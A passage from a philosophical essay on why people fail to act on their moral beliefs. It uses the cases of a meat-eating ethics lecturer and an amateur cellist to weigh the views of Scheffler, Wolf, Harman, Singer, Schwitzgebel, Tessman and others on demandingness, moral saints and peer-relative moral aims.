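It may be carelessness, since Max knows that people make convenient exceptions for themselves and could have guarded against it. Introspection is unreliable, so he needs a check that doesn't depend on his own sense of being reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that academics state openly which conclusions they would prefer not to reach, and that they write in dialogue with opponents they respect. Max could have lunch with the student whose objection he demolished that morning and try out the same objection on her. This would take little effort, which is a reason to blame him for not doing it. The auditor has less warning, because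 nothing about her day suggests that she needs a check, and much of the fault may belong to whoever arranged for the client to pay her firm.

Max may instead want not to know. Suppose he turns off any film about slaughterhouses and changes the subject when a colleague mentions a farm she has visited. He can avoid these things so reliably only if he has some idea of what he would learn from them. He may be sincere when he says at the counter that he sees nothing wrong with this burger, but his avoidance is part of the reason he sees nothing wrong. If he turned off a film while suspecting that he ought to watch it, he did act against his own judgment then.

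## The gap as a reasonable feature of a good life

According to all these explanations, something is wrong with a person who does not act on a moral belief. A hypothetical cellist, Nadia, plays in an amateur quartet two evenings a week. She accepts Peter Singer's argument that we ought to prevent great suffering whenever we can do so without giving up anything comparably important, and concludes that she morally ought to spend those evenings raising money for mosquito nets. She has not deceived herself about the nets, and she has no craving to play. She still goes to rehearsal, and she thinks this is perfectly sensible.

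Her friends might agree with her for any of three reasons:

- Morality doesn't ask her to give up the quartet, so her belief is false and she should drop it.
- Morality does ask her to give it up, but she has other reasons too, and morality doesn't always outweigh them.
- Complete devotion to people in need is an ideal, and anyone who has ideals falls short of them.

"Nobody's perfect" could mean any of these, but they lead to different advice. If morality requires less than Nadia thinks, she should close the gap by changing her mind. If other reasons can outweigh morality, she can keep her belief and go on spending her Tuesdays as she does. If she is falling short of an ideal, she should presumably try to get closer to it.

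### A permission to favour oneself

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, offers a way to test whether Nadia's belief is false. Consequentialists, as he describes them, think people must always do whatever has the best results overall, judged impartially. Nadia should then spend her evenings wherever they would do the most good. Some consequentialists reply that people know their own needs best and work better when they are happy, so they should spend a good deal of time on themselves. But this reply would justify a rehearsal only if it had the best results, and on Scheffler's view, Nadia may sometimes rehearse even when it doesn't.

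He rejects the idea of giving people time off from morality, such as half of every week. This would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist could do anything at all. Instead, he would let people give their own interests extra weight all the time. A person may decline to bring about a better outcome as long as

G ≤ M × S

Here G is how much better the outcome would be overall, S is what the person would have to sacrifice, and M is the extra weight. Suppose M is 10 and Nadia would lose 5 by giving up the quartet. She may keep playing unless giving it up would make things better overall by more than 50. Her own loss counts in the total, so other people would have to gain more than 55. If they would gain 40 from her fundraising, she may go to rehearsal. If they would gain 100, she has to give up the quartet. She may always choose to raise the money,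 and doing so when she doesn't have to is supererogatory, meaning it goes beyond her duty.

Scheffler does not say how large M should be, though how much Nadia has to do for others depends heavily on it. Mosquito nets are cheap and can save children's lives, so she may well have to give up the quartet if M is 10, but if M is 10,000, she may hardly have to do anything for anyone.

The formula also seems to permit too much. If Nadia could gain 5 by sabotaging another cellist's audition, the formula would allow this as long as the other cellist lost no more than 55. Shelly Kagan raised an objection of this kind, and Scheffler later changed the permission to avoid it. Kagan (1984), in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, also finds Scheffler's argument for such a permission inadequate. Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, keeps the permission but drops the fixed proportion.

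Even the original version does little to justify Max's choice. Suppose that he loses 0.1 by choosing the stew over the burger. He may then refuse the stew only if it would make things better overall by no more than 1, and he teaches that the animal's suffering matters much more than a slightly nicer lunch. Counting the thousands of burgers he would give up as a vegetarian doesn't help him, because the benefits add up along with his losses. If he loses 0.1 with each stew and each makes things better by 3, then over 2,500 stews he loses 250 and things get better by 7,500, which is still three times the formula's limit.

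He would do better to argue that one customer makes no difference to how many animals a farm raises, so G is close to zero. But that argument is about farming and doesn't require giving his own interests extra weight.

Scheffler also points out that a demand not to harm usually leaves people free to do many other things, while a demand to help can take up their whole day. Max can eat anything else on the menu, but Nadia would lose her evenings.

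Morality might require less of Max for other reasons. Shahar (2021), in *Why It's OK to Eat Meat*, shares many of vegetarians' worries about the meat industry but argues that an ethical person can go on eating ordinary supermarket meat. Lomasky (2014), in *Is It Wrong to Eat Animals?*, argues that philosophers underestimate how much eating meat contributes to excellent lives. If either is right, Max should change his lecture rather than his diet. But he can answer every objection his students raise, and as long as he finds his answers convincing, he can't defend himself with these arguments. Even if one of them is right, he would be like Huckleberry Finn, who believed he was doing wrong when he wasn't.

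### Wolf on moral saints

Susan Wolf would agree that giving up the cello would make Nadia a morally better person. But *Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) argues that what would make someone morally better doesn't settle how they should live.

Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and describes two kinds. The Loving Saint finds his happiness in other people's happiness, so he helps them gladly. The Rational Saint wants much the same things as everyone else but gives them up out of duty.

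Wolf first argues that someone who is always feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Nobody needs any one of these for a good life, but a life with nothing of the kind seems barren. Some good qualities conflict with sainthood more directly. A sarcastic wit requires some resignation about people's faults, while a saint would keep looking for the best in people. Wolf also doubts that anyone could justify making a duck pâté in pastry if they had to compare it with everything else they could do with the same resources. Fine cooking depends on a decision not to justify every activity this way, and a saint would never make that decision.

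Wolf thinks the problem with saints is more than one-sidedness. A concert pianist may also have no time for novels or tennis, but she gives them up because she loves music more. A saint's desire to be as good as possible is supposed to rank above all his other desires, however strong they are. If a Loving Saint cheerfully cancels his fishing trip whenever someone needs him, we may wonder whether he ever loved fishing. A Rational Saint may love fishing but never allow himself to do it.

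Wolf's argument relies on the claim that some of the qualities saints lack, such as wit and musicianship, are good and that people are right to admire and develop them. If so, people may find saints unattractive for reasons other than the guilt saints make them feel. Wolf accepts that our reluctance to give up things we enjoy is no argument against sainthood.

Critics such as Michael Stocker treated the flaws of a perfect utilitarian or a perfect Kantian as flaws in the theory, but Wolf doesn't want to revise moral theory. We could count creativity and style as moral virtues, but then we would have to blame people for being dull. We would also lose something if Nadia played the cello because it was virtuous and not because she loved it. Wolf also doesn't claim that kindness stops being morally better beyond a certain point. She thinks Jane Austen is as good a role model as Mother Teresa,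 but finds it absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was morally better.

Wolf gives up the assumption that it is always better to be morally better. She says we can also judge lives from the point of view of individual perfection, asking what kinds of lives are good and what kinds of people it would be good to be. This is different from asking what is in our interest, since a Loving Saint may be very happy, but Wolf thinks many of us would be sorry if our children became one. Considerations from each point of view carry some weight in the other, and she doubts that any further theory could determine how much. So Nadia has good reasons to play the cello and needs no moral justification for it, but she has no formula for deciding when to stop.

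A chef who has spent twenty years mastering French cooking could use this argument to defend some of her meat dishes. Max can't use it to defend much, because eating a cafeteria burger isn't an accomplishment. He likes burgers, but Wolf has said that liking something isn't enough. Choosing the stew wouldn't make him less witty or leave him less time to practise the oboe.

### Real saints

In *Saints* (1984), Robert Adams replies that Wolf's saints are nothing like real ones. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended many people, and saints have often been so interesting that others left everything to follow them.

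Adams thinks Wolf goes wrong because she combines three definitions of a saint. She says that a saint's every action is as morally good as possible, that a saint is as morally worthy as a person can be, and that a commitment to other people's welfare dominates a saint's life. A person can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Someone who takes a half-hour nap could have spent the time examining her conscience, but we don't normally think less of her for that. Albert Schweitzer kept a piano while doing humanitarian work in Africa, and played it even before he realised that this would help him raise money. Many people regard him as a saint, although he could probably have used the time in morally better ways.

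Adams's own explanation is religious. He thinks saints devote themselves to God, who cares about beauty and learning as well as morality, so he sees no reason why Bach or Aquinas could not have been a saint. This explanation is little help to Nadia if she is an atheist.

*What Moral Saints Look Like* (Carbonell, 2009) gives a secular example, Paul Farmer, a doctor who built a clinic in rural Haiti and treated some of the world's poorest patients. He slept about four hours a night and took no salary for the work. He was also sarcastic and often pessimistic, and people wanted to be around him. He called his patients "the shafted" and once gift-wrapped a six-pack of beer for a homeless alcoholic patient at Christmas.

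Carbonell argues that Wolf's saint would be bad at being a saint. If he always thought the best of people, he would trust the wrong ones, and if he thought the best of them only when they deserved it, he wouldn't be irritating. If he never rested, he would also wear himself out and help fewer people.

Carbonell thinks we dislike the saints Wolf imagines because we picture people who are obsessed with being moral. If you had asked Farmer what he was passionate about, he would have talked about treating tuberculosis. Her view is close to Michael Smith's complaint about moral fetishism, although she doesn't think a concern for morality has to displace a concern for patients.

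Wolf could reply that Farmer doesn't meet her definition. He sometimes relaxed with a celebrity magazine in an airport, which was probably not the morally best thing he could have done. But if her definition excludes both Farmer and Schweitzer, it is hard to see why anyone should worry about meeting it.

These replies show that great moral commitment need not make people dull, but they may still have to give up other things of value. Farmer had little time for hobbies, and Adams admits that Gandhi could hardly have been a world-class violinist as well. He also agrees with Wolf that nobody should make morality, narrowly understood, the object of their highest devotion. Carbonell accepts that moral standards are still in real tension with other standards for a good life. So Nadia can still say that a life with music in it may be a good one to choose, even if it isn't the morally best one.

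But Adams points out that Wolf's reason not to devote your whole life to morality is not a reason to break moral rules, unless those rules require every good deed, as a strict utilitarian might think they do. Nadia's case is difficult because, if Singer is right, the rules may require her to give up the quartet. Max can't complain that vegetarianism would take over his life, since it would affect only his meals.

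### Projects and the authority of morality

Suppose that without music, Nadia would see little point in getting up in the morning. Bernard Williams argued that some projects give people their reason to go on living, and that it is therefore unreasonable to demand that someone abandon such a project for the impartial good. Scheffler's formula would count giving up the project as a very large loss. But for Williams, a person who has lost everything she lives for may have no reason to care about gains and losses, or about morality.

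Williams also thought that people sometimes look for moral justification where it doesn't belong. If a man can save only one of two drowning people and one of them is his wife, we hope he saves her because she is his wife. If he also has to reflect that morality permits this, he has "one thought too many". Wolf applies the phrase to a utilitarian who enjoys novels but would give them up as soon as they stopped adding to the general happiness.

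But it matters what the project is. Lisa Rivera argues in *Sacrifices, aspirations and morality* that Williams's claims about integrity and meaning are unconvincing if a project can have any content. Scheffler gives the example of a sadist who earns his living by torturing political prisoners. He may live for this work, but nobody thinks that gives him a good reason to continue. So a defender of Nadia has to say why music is worth living for, as Wolf does when she calls musicianship a good quality.

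In *The Limits of Moral Authority* (2016), Dale Dorsey goes further than Williams. He argues that we can't assume people ought to do what morality requires. Morality, like prudence and etiquette, is one standard for assessing an action, and it takes a further argument to show that any of these standards settles what a person ought to do all things considered. Dorsey thinks morality sometimes doesn't settle this. A person may then be free to do what morality forbids, and in some cases she may even be wrong, all things considered, to do what it requires.

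Moral rationalists would find this hard to accept, because they think morality can't require Nadia to stay away from rehearsal if she has most reason to go. They would say that the value of music has already reduced what morality requires of her, much as it does on Scheffler's account. She goes to rehearsal either way, but the dispute affects what she should believe. If the rationalists are right, she was mistaken to think that morality required her to raise money, and she should stop thinking so. If Dorsey is right, her belief may be true, and she can reasonably hold it for the rest of her life without acting on it, which makes this the clearest case of a gap that isn't anybody's failure.

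Max might welcome Dorsey's view, which would mean that he isn't confused if he thinks eating the burger is morally wrong but still what he should do on balance. But to be right about that, he needs a reason that outweighs the moral one, and his only reason is that burgers taste better than stew. Williams's argument doesn't help Max either, because it applies to things people live for, and cafeteria food isn't one of them.

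### Mistakes that morality permits

In *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, Elizabeth Harman (2016) thinks philosophers have overlooked a kind of failing that is less serious than wrongdoing. Unlike Dorsey, she holds that if an act is morally wrong, we ought not to do it, all things considered. But she argues that some acts are morally permissible even though moral reasons settle that we ought not to do them. She calls any act that moral reasons rule out in this way a moral mistake, whether or not it is wrong.

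In Harman's main example, a professor named Amanda gets an email at eleven at night from Joe, a struggling student, with the third draft of a paper due at noon the next day. He will lose his scholarship if he fails the class. Commenting on the draft would take Amanda half an hour, and her two-year-old will wake her early. She has already commented on two drafts, so she has no obligation to read a third. Harman says it could still be true that she should read it, simply because it would help Joe so much. In that case, if Amanda goes to bed, she makes a moral mistake but does nothing wrong.

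Not every missed chance to be generous is a mistake. After working for years towards her dream job, Brenda learns that an acquaintance who would benefit from it more is also applying. It would be generous of Brenda to withdraw, but Harman thinks she shouldn't, all things considered. Nadia therefore has to ask whether she is more like Amanda or Brenda.

Harman thinks we can criticize Amanda for going to bed, but that Joe's resenting her would be inappropriate. In *Blameless Moral Criticism*, Schönherr (2023) argues that minor moral mistakes need an account of criticism separate from blame, and uses disappointment as his example. Joe, for instance, might reasonably be disappointed in Amanda.

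Other permissible mistakes may deserve some blame. If you take the best seat on a train and a couple behind you can't sit together, you have treated them badly, even if you were entitled to the seat.

Harman suggests that eating meat may be a permissible mistake, an idea to which she later devoted a chapter, *Eating meat as a morally permissible moral mistake*. This would explain why many vegetarians avoid meat on principle but happily eat with people who order steak, which would be strange if they thought eating it was seriously wrong, though politeness could also explain their behavior. If Harman is right, calling meat-eating wrong exaggerates the failing, and saying only that vegetarianism would be morally better understates it.

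This defence might help Max more than the others, because he said in class only that eating meat is bad. But Amanda is free to go to bed partly because she is tired and has already done a lot for Joe, and Max has no such excuse. He would have to argue that his burger is more like the seat on the train. Even if he succeeded, he would have shown only that eating it isn't wrong, though he still ought not to, all things considered. His lunch would be a smaller failing, but that wouldn't make it reasonable.

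*Confessions of a Cheeseburger Ethicist* excuses such failings because the effort of correcting them might do more good elsewhere. Its author has given over $10,000 to help farmed animals and considers this vastly more important than avoiding meat. That is sensible for someone who finds it very hard to give up meat and is doing something better. But the essay also says that anyone who could easily become vegan should do so. Max only needs to move about two metres along the counter, and nothing in his story suggests that he is putting his effort into anything else instead.

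### Living with ideals

Nadia might instead think of a life of complete devotion to others as an ideal. *Moral Aspirations and Ideals* (Brownlee, 2010) defines an ideal as a conception of perfection, or a model of excellence, around which people can shape their thoughts and actions. An aspiration is a person's attitude towards an ideal, such as steadfast commitment, striving or deep longing. If someone matches her ideal of patience completely, she has nothing left to strive for. Kant similarly thought of virtue as an ideal that we can't reach but have a duty to keep approaching.

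This makes some gaps between belief and conduct ordinary. A teacher who wants to be endlessly patient falls short of her ideal when she snaps at a pupil. If she never fell short, we might suspect that her ideal was too easy. She could close the gap by deciding that moderate patience was enough, but she would probably become a worse teacher.

People also have more than one ideal. Buss (2022) writes that everyone is committed to being good enough in various ways, and argues that our ideals limit how far coherence is possible or even desirable. Nadia wants to be a good cellist, a good friend and someone who helps people in need, but she can't spend the same evening on more than one of these. If she could fully live up to only one of them, she might reasonably prefer to fall somewhat short of all three.

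The danger is that people can call anything an ideal. A man who regularly lies to his wife can't excuse himself by saying that he aspires to honesty, because she is entitled to the truth now. We need to know whether a moral belief concerns something a person may approach gradually or something he already owes to somebody. Max's students could fairly ask which kind of belief he has about meat. If he owes it to animals not to pay for their suffering, he can't meet that obligation by admiring vegetarians.

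Even if vegetarianism is only an ideal, aspiring to it takes some effort. Crockett's *The Role of Positive and Negative Moral Comparisons in Aspirational Projects* starts from Karen Stohr's book *Minding the Gap*, which treats moral improvement as a practical project that has to allow for people's psychological limits. An aspiring vegetarian might allow for hers by eating meat only at weekends, or by first giving up the meat lunches she likes least. If she has cut down from ten burgers a week to two, and hopes to get to none, she can truthfully say that she is still some way from her ideal. Max, who eats as many burgers as he did ten years ago, has made no such progress.

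## The gap as a real but ordinary moral failing

Nadia thinks it is sensible to keep spending evenings with her quartet, although she believes she morally ought to spend them raising money. Peter Singer would say she is acting wrongly, as is nearly everyone who could afford to give more. If he is right, the gap is a real moral failing, and its being common does not excuse it.

### Singer's argument

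Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal who lacked food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million, but had spent over £275 million on developing the Concorde airliner. His argument runs roughly as follows:

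1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we morally ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on things of much less importance.
4. So they morally ought to give the money away, and it is wrong not to.

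Singer illustrates the second step with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and pull the child out, since muddy clothes are nothing compared with a death. Singer then argues that distance makes no moral difference, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim on us as the child. The number of other people who could help doesn't matter either. If several bystanders are watching the child drown, the passer-by still has to wade in. Singer also rejects the argument that nobody owes more than £5 because £5 from everybody would be enough, since this would follow only if everybody were actually giving £5.

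The second step is the strong version of Singer's principle. It would require people to keep giving until another pound would cause them as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them almost as poor as the refugees. He also offers a moderate version, which requires us to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Under this version, Nadia might be able to keep her quartet, if music is morally significant, but she couldn't buy a new coat just to look smart.

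Singer thinks the strong version is correct. He offers the moderate one to show that people in rich countries would live very differently if they followed even a principle that hardly anyone would deny. In a later postscript, he accepts John Arthur's point that the moderate version is too easy to escape, because a person could claim that dressing well is morally significant. But he thinks most people would admit that they spend a lot on things they themselves consider morally insignificant.

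Most people would say that the man who believes in famine relief but never gets round to giving could be more generous. If Singer is right, the man is failing in a duty, as he would be if he walked past the child drowning in the pond. Singer expects such failures because most people are somewhat self-interested, so very few will do everything they ought to do. But he thinks it would be dishonest to treat this as evidence that they don't have to. He says philosophers, too, should act on their conclusions and can at least make a start.

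### Unger and Kagan

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, tries to explain why so few people feel they are doing wrong by not giving. A packet of rehydration salts that could save a child from fatal diarrhoea cost about 15 cents. Unger multiplies this by twenty to allow for overheads, transport and repeated treatment, and concludes that a $100 cheque to UNICEF would save more than thirty children. People who first hear this often think it would be seriously wrong not to give, but they soon get used to the idea and come to see giving as good but optional. In 1993, UNICEF's American committee sent mailings to over four million people whose past behaviour suggested they were unusually likely to give, and less than 1% of each mailing's recipients gave anything.

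Unger thinks people's first response is right, and defends it with two cases that the University of Vermont's *Unger's Living High & Letting Die, Ch. 2* presents as a puzzle. In one, a driver finds a man with a badly injured leg but leaves him by the road, because his blood would do over $5,000 of damage to the leather seats of a vintage car. The man loses his leg. In the other, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF asking for $100. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person who threw away the letter, although the driver would have had to pay far more to prevent far less harm.

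Unger considers many differences between such cases, including distance, urgency and the number of other people who could help, and argues that none of them justifies judging the cases differently. He thinks we do so partly because giving feels futile when millions of children will remain in need whatever we do. He admits that saving a child may cost more than $3. But if the driver should have paid $5,000 to save one leg, a much higher cost for saving a child would not excuse throwing away the letter.

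There may still be a real difference between rescue and charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes someone who comes across a drowning child on her way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. Many people think she should stop for the child. But if she had only a general duty to do good, she should keep going. She therefore seems to have a separate, stronger duty to rescue people in front of her. In that case, Singer and Unger can't assume that we owe distant strangers as much as we owe the child in the pond. But even a weaker duty might require people to give when it costs them very little.

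Shelly Kagan defends strict moral demands by asking why they should have any limit, and his article on consequentialism examines several attempts to justify one. Thomas Nagel argued that someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise that other people don't share. Kagan objects that if Nadia's reason to practise the cello outweighs her reasons to help strangers, it is unclear why she may give up the cello for their sake, as nearly everyone thinks she may. David Heyd held that personal reasons and reasons to help others can't be compared in strength. This would explain why Nadia may choose either, but not why she must stop practising to save a life when she would lose almost nothing by doing so.

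A successful defence of limits has to leave Nadia free to decide whether to make large sacrifices, while still requiring her to make small ones. Kagan found no argument that did this, and suggested that our belief in limits might be mistaken. He was less cautious in *The limits of morality* (Kagan, 1989), where he wrote that we all fail to meet the demands of morality. He called this claim "deeply counterintuitive" but true.

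### The demandingness objection

Most philosophers have not followed him (Berkey 2012, *Against Moderate Morality*). Many think that a moral theory that requires this much of people must be false. This is the demandingness objection, and it is usually raised against consequentialism. If people must always do whatever has the best results, it is wrong for them to watch television when they could be volunteering at a food bank, and wrong to volunteer there if they could do more good by delivering medicine abroad.

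Singer's pond example doesn't answer this objection, because the rescuer loses so little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Singer would need an example in which someone was clearly morally required to give up something like both legs to save the child, and few people believe anyone is required to do that.

David Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), replies that the objection counts only some of the costs. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but somewhat reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets the other. According to the objection, a theory that requires Joe to give up a kidney demands too much of him. But Sally would die under a theory that allows him to refuse, so if the size of the cost were what mattered, she would have the stronger complaint.

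People who listen only to Joe must therefore think that burdens a theory requires someone to bear matter more than burdens it allows someone to suffer. Consequentialists deny this, so the objection assumes they are wrong and can't show that they are. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016) adds that supposedly moderate views are much worse for the poorest people than consequentialism is for the rich.

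One response is that a moral demand is a demand on the person who has the duty. Allowing Joe to keep his kidney demands nothing of Sally, even though she dies as a result. Sobel accepts that we can use the word "demand" this way, but says we would then need to explain why the losses morality demands matter more than other losses. Perhaps they do here because the kidney is part of Joe's body, and he should decide what happens to it. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about Joe's rights, not about how much he would lose, and it would be harder to make about the money he spends on theatre tickets.

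Sobel's argument means that Nadia can't justify her evenings simply by pointing out how much she would lose. It doesn't show that consequentialism is true, and he thinks there may be other grounds for rejecting it. The man who never gets round to giving is in a weaker position than Nadia. Even if there is a limit to what morality can require, filling in a form and giving away money he would hardly miss is unlikely to exceed it.

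### Aiming for the middle

Singer remarks that what people do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. If everyone thinks a rich man is very generous for giving away 5% of his income, a proposal that he give away half will sound absurd. Schwitzgebel's empirical thesis is that most people set their moral standards this way. They look at how their peers behave and aim to be about as good, neither among the best nor among the worst. They don't try to be good, or even to avoid doing wrong, by any fixed standard.

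This would explain why Max's lecture has so little effect on what he eats. When the arguments convinced him that eating meat was bad, he lowered his opinion of nearly everyone, including his colleagues, family, friends and himself. But he was still behaving no worse than the people around him, so if he only wanted to be as good as they were, he had no reason to stop eating meat.

Schwitzgebel supports the thesis with a study of theft in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing about a ton of fossilised wood a month. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues put one of four signs at the start of a path, laid out marked pieces of wood, and counted how many were missing two hours later. They rotated the signs among three paths over five weekends.

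| What the sign told visitors | Marked pieces taken |
|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 (1.67%) |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 (5.33%) |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 (5.00%) |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 19 of 240 (7.92%) |

Visitors took nearly five times as large a share of the pieces after reading that many others had stolen wood as after reading a request not to remove it. But comparing the sign about theft with the one that said nearly everyone left the wood alone is a better test of Schwitzgebel's thesis, because both told visitors what their peers had done. The difference in theft between these two signs was small enough to be due to chance. If visitors mainly wanted to match their peers, the second sign should have worked very well. Instead, they took three times as many pieces after reading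 it as after reading the request.

Schwitzgebel himself points out that a theft rate of 8% is consistent with 92% of visitors following a fixed rule against stealing. These figures are percentages of pieces of wood, and the case for his caution is stronger if we count visitors instead. Some 2,655 visitors took part and 55 marked pieces went missing, so at least about 98% of visitors left the marked pieces alone.

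Other studies show larger effects. In experiments where people could share money with a stranger or keep it, about 50% to 70% of choices were selfish, depending on what participants heard about earlier players. Even so, most participants may have been unaffected. Schwitzgebel adds that people who learn that others are misbehaving may change their minds about what is wrong, rather than knowingly lower their standards. They may decide, for instance, that something so common can't be very bad. He notes that much of this research comes from a few laboratories, and that other researchers have questioned its methods and whether its results can be repeated. He therefore offers his thesis as a conjecture.

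### What people think they are aiming at

Many studies find that people consider themselves fairer and more honest than average. Critics argue that this counts against Schwitzgebel's thesis. If people wanted only to be average and believed they were already better than that, they could relax until they thought they were average, but they don't seem to do this.

At a conference dinner, a well-known ethicist told Schwitzgebel that he was aiming for a moral B+. When Schwitzgebel later asked to quote him by name, the ethicist denied holding this view. Schwitzgebel doubts that most people who say such things are aiming that high. A student who wants a B+ should work harder after getting a C+ and could ease off after an A. If she is disappointed by the C+ but does nothing about it, she was only hoping for a B+. So he thinks we should judge people's moral aims by how they adjust their behaviour,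 not by what they say.

This reply could make the thesis trivial. If whatever level of behaviour people end up at counts as their aim, most people must be aiming near the middle. To make a more substantial claim, Schwitzgebel needs evidence that people adjust in both directions when they learn how they compare with others. Some of the research he cites on household energy fits this. People were more likely to cut back after learning that they used more than their neighbours, and sometimes increased their use after learning that they used less. But it is unclear how many of them thought of their energy use as a moral matter.

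There is another way to explain why people who think they are above average behave no better than others. They may sincerely aim for a B+ but fall short without realizing it, because they overestimate their own conduct. In that case, their aims are high enough, and the fault is in how they judge themselves.

### Low aims, weakness and bias

Three diners might all believe that eating meat is bad and each still order a burger. One is weak-willed, one is biased and one has low aims.

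| Diner | What he thinks at the counter | What might change his order |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | I should be having the stew. | Being unable to see or smell the grill |
| Biased | This burger is an exception. | Hearing someone else use the same excuse |
| Low aims | This is bad, but so is what everyone else is eating. | His colleagues giving up meat |

The diner with low aims isn't struggling and doesn't need an excuse. He may not be acting against his better judgment either, since he may think that, all things considered, being as good as his colleagues is good enough. Diane fits this description best. She shows no sign of struggle and doesn't pretend her cheeseburger is an exception. Low aims would also explain how Max could eat burgers for ten years without resolving to stop.

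We can't tell from a single theft whether someone is rationalizing or has low moral aims. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* describes interviews with people who had taken wood. Their main excuse was that taking such a small piece did no harm, and most of those who took a little chip didn't regard it as stealing. These visitors were rationalizing. A visitor with low aims would have said that it was stealing, but that plenty of people did it.

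### Four excuses

Schwitzgebel argues that aiming to be about as moral as our peers is somewhat bad but not terrible. He compares it to being a B-minus student. Our peers help strangers and stand by their friends, so we do some good by copying them. But they also neglect their promises, favour good-looking people and support institutions that ruin other people's lives. He thinks we deserve some blame if we aim only to match them, and he rejects four excuses for doing so.

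Max might say that he never claimed to be a saint. Schwitzgebel agrees with Wolf that it can be reasonable not to want to be one. He even thinks it is often reasonable to act immorally when morality conflicts with something else a person values deeply. But Max could be much better than average without becoming a saint. Most of us know people who are kinder and more reliable than we are and don't seem to lead dull or miserable lives.

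If everyone around Max eats meat, he might think it unfair to blame him for doing the same. Schwitzgebel replies that some standards don't depend on what others do. An insurance adjuster who rejects a sick person's claim on flimsy grounds, betting that she won't sue, acts wrongly even if most of his colleagues would do the same. It may be unfair to blame him more than them, but he still deserves some blame. Schwitzgebel also objects to making up for bad behaviour in one area with good behaviour in another. Few people would say out loud that it was fine to insult a cashier because they were going to help clean up a river that afternoon.

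Liam Murphy has a better argument from fairness. He holds that each of us has to do only what we would have to do if everyone did their part. If two people could save a life by paying $10 each and one refuses, his view has the awkward implication that the other has no duty to pay the full $20. But even if Murphy is right, most people give less than their fair share, so his view doesn't justify giving as little as they do.

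Schwitzgebel illustrates the third excuse, the happy coincidence defence, with his own travel. He often travels to give talks, which takes him away from his children and students and pollutes the air. He could tell himself that his travels make him a wiser father and a better teacher, and that his philosophy benefits the world enough to justify the pollution. Any of this might be true, but he suspects he would be rationalizing, because it would be convenient if the trip he wants to take were also best for everyone.

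Finally, someone might say they are already doing the most they can and trying harder would backfire. A new vegan who adopts the strictest diet may be eating cheeseburgers again within months, when a more modest change might have lasted. Schwitzgebel accepts this excuse from a homeless mother of three who has kept her family together through a cold winter. He doubts it is true of most people who are rude to cashiers or months late in commenting on a student's work.

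He concludes that people should either accept the criticism they deserve or change. Accepting the criticism may not achieve much. Max has been telling his students for ten years that eating meat is bad. Admitting his fault keeps him from deceiving himself, but it doesn't help the animals he eats, and it has become part of a comfortable routine.

### Failures that nobody could avoid

Max could easily do better, but Lisa Tessman thinks people sometimes fail morally even when they could not have succeeded. In *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (2017), a Blog of the APA interview about her book *Moral Failure*, she describes two ways this can happen. A person may have two moral requirements that she can't fulfil together, and the one she doesn't choose still applies. Or she may have to respond to needs too great for anyone to meet. The overstretched nurse who can't sit with her frightened patient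 might be an example of either.

Most people would say that the nurse did nothing wrong, because "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is morally required to do the impossible. Tessman rejects this principle. She argues that we sometimes feel, without reasoning about it, that we must do something, and that we can keep feeling this even after we learn that we can't. We could weigh the patient's needs against other values to judge whether the feeling is justified. But Tessman thinks that when we love someone, even considering such a trade can be a kind of betrayal, so we should sometimes trust the feeling without questioning it.

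Nomy Arpaly objected that people tend to judge only themselves this way. The nurse may feel she has failed, while everyone around her thinks she did all she could. Arpaly asked why we should trust the nurse's view over theirs. Tessman replied that we want other people to find it unthinkable to abandon or harm us, and that they can't feel this way without sometimes feeling bound to do the impossible. This is a good reason to be glad the nurse feels as she does, but it is less clearly a reason to think she has failed, because she could feel deep regret for the patient without having done anything wrong.

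If Tessman is right, Nadia would fail some people even if she gave up the quartet, since there would always be more children who needed nets. But this doesn't give her more to do. Tessman says that impossible requirements make moral life extremely difficult, not extremely demanding, because nobody can act on them. These requirements also don't excuse Nadia from helping the children she could help on the evenings she spends at rehearsal.

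## Does moral belief change what people do?

Suppose one of Max's students, Priya, has never seen anything wrong with eating meat, and his lecture convinces her that it is bad. She still might not eat less meat.

If internalists are right that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation, Priya now feels at least a slight pull away from burgers. She may still order one, but across a few hundred students like her, a slight pull should change some orders, so the class as a whole should eat a little less meat. Externalists expect lunches to change only among students who also care about doing right. If Schwitzgebel is right that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, Priya will change very little unless her friends change too.

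All three views are compatible with a small average effect, so measuring the average can show how much moral belief matters in practice but won't easily settle which view is right.

### Moral reasoning and moral identity

Psychologists first looked for correlations between moral reasoning and behaviour. In 1980, Augusto Blasi reviewed dozens of these studies, most of which used Kohlberg's stages to describe how people reasoned. He concluded that reasoning and behaviour are related, but more closely for some kinds of behaviour than for others. The evidence was strongest for a difference in reasoning between delinquents and other people, and weaker for honesty and altruism. There was little sign that people at the highest stages were better at resisting social pressure when they had to act.

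A person's stage of moral development describes how she reasons, not what she concludes. Two people at the same stage may disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, so these studies test moral belief only indirectly. Blasi came to think that judgment alone doesn't fully explain action. He suggested that people act on their moral judgments more reliably when being moral is central to their sense of who they are.

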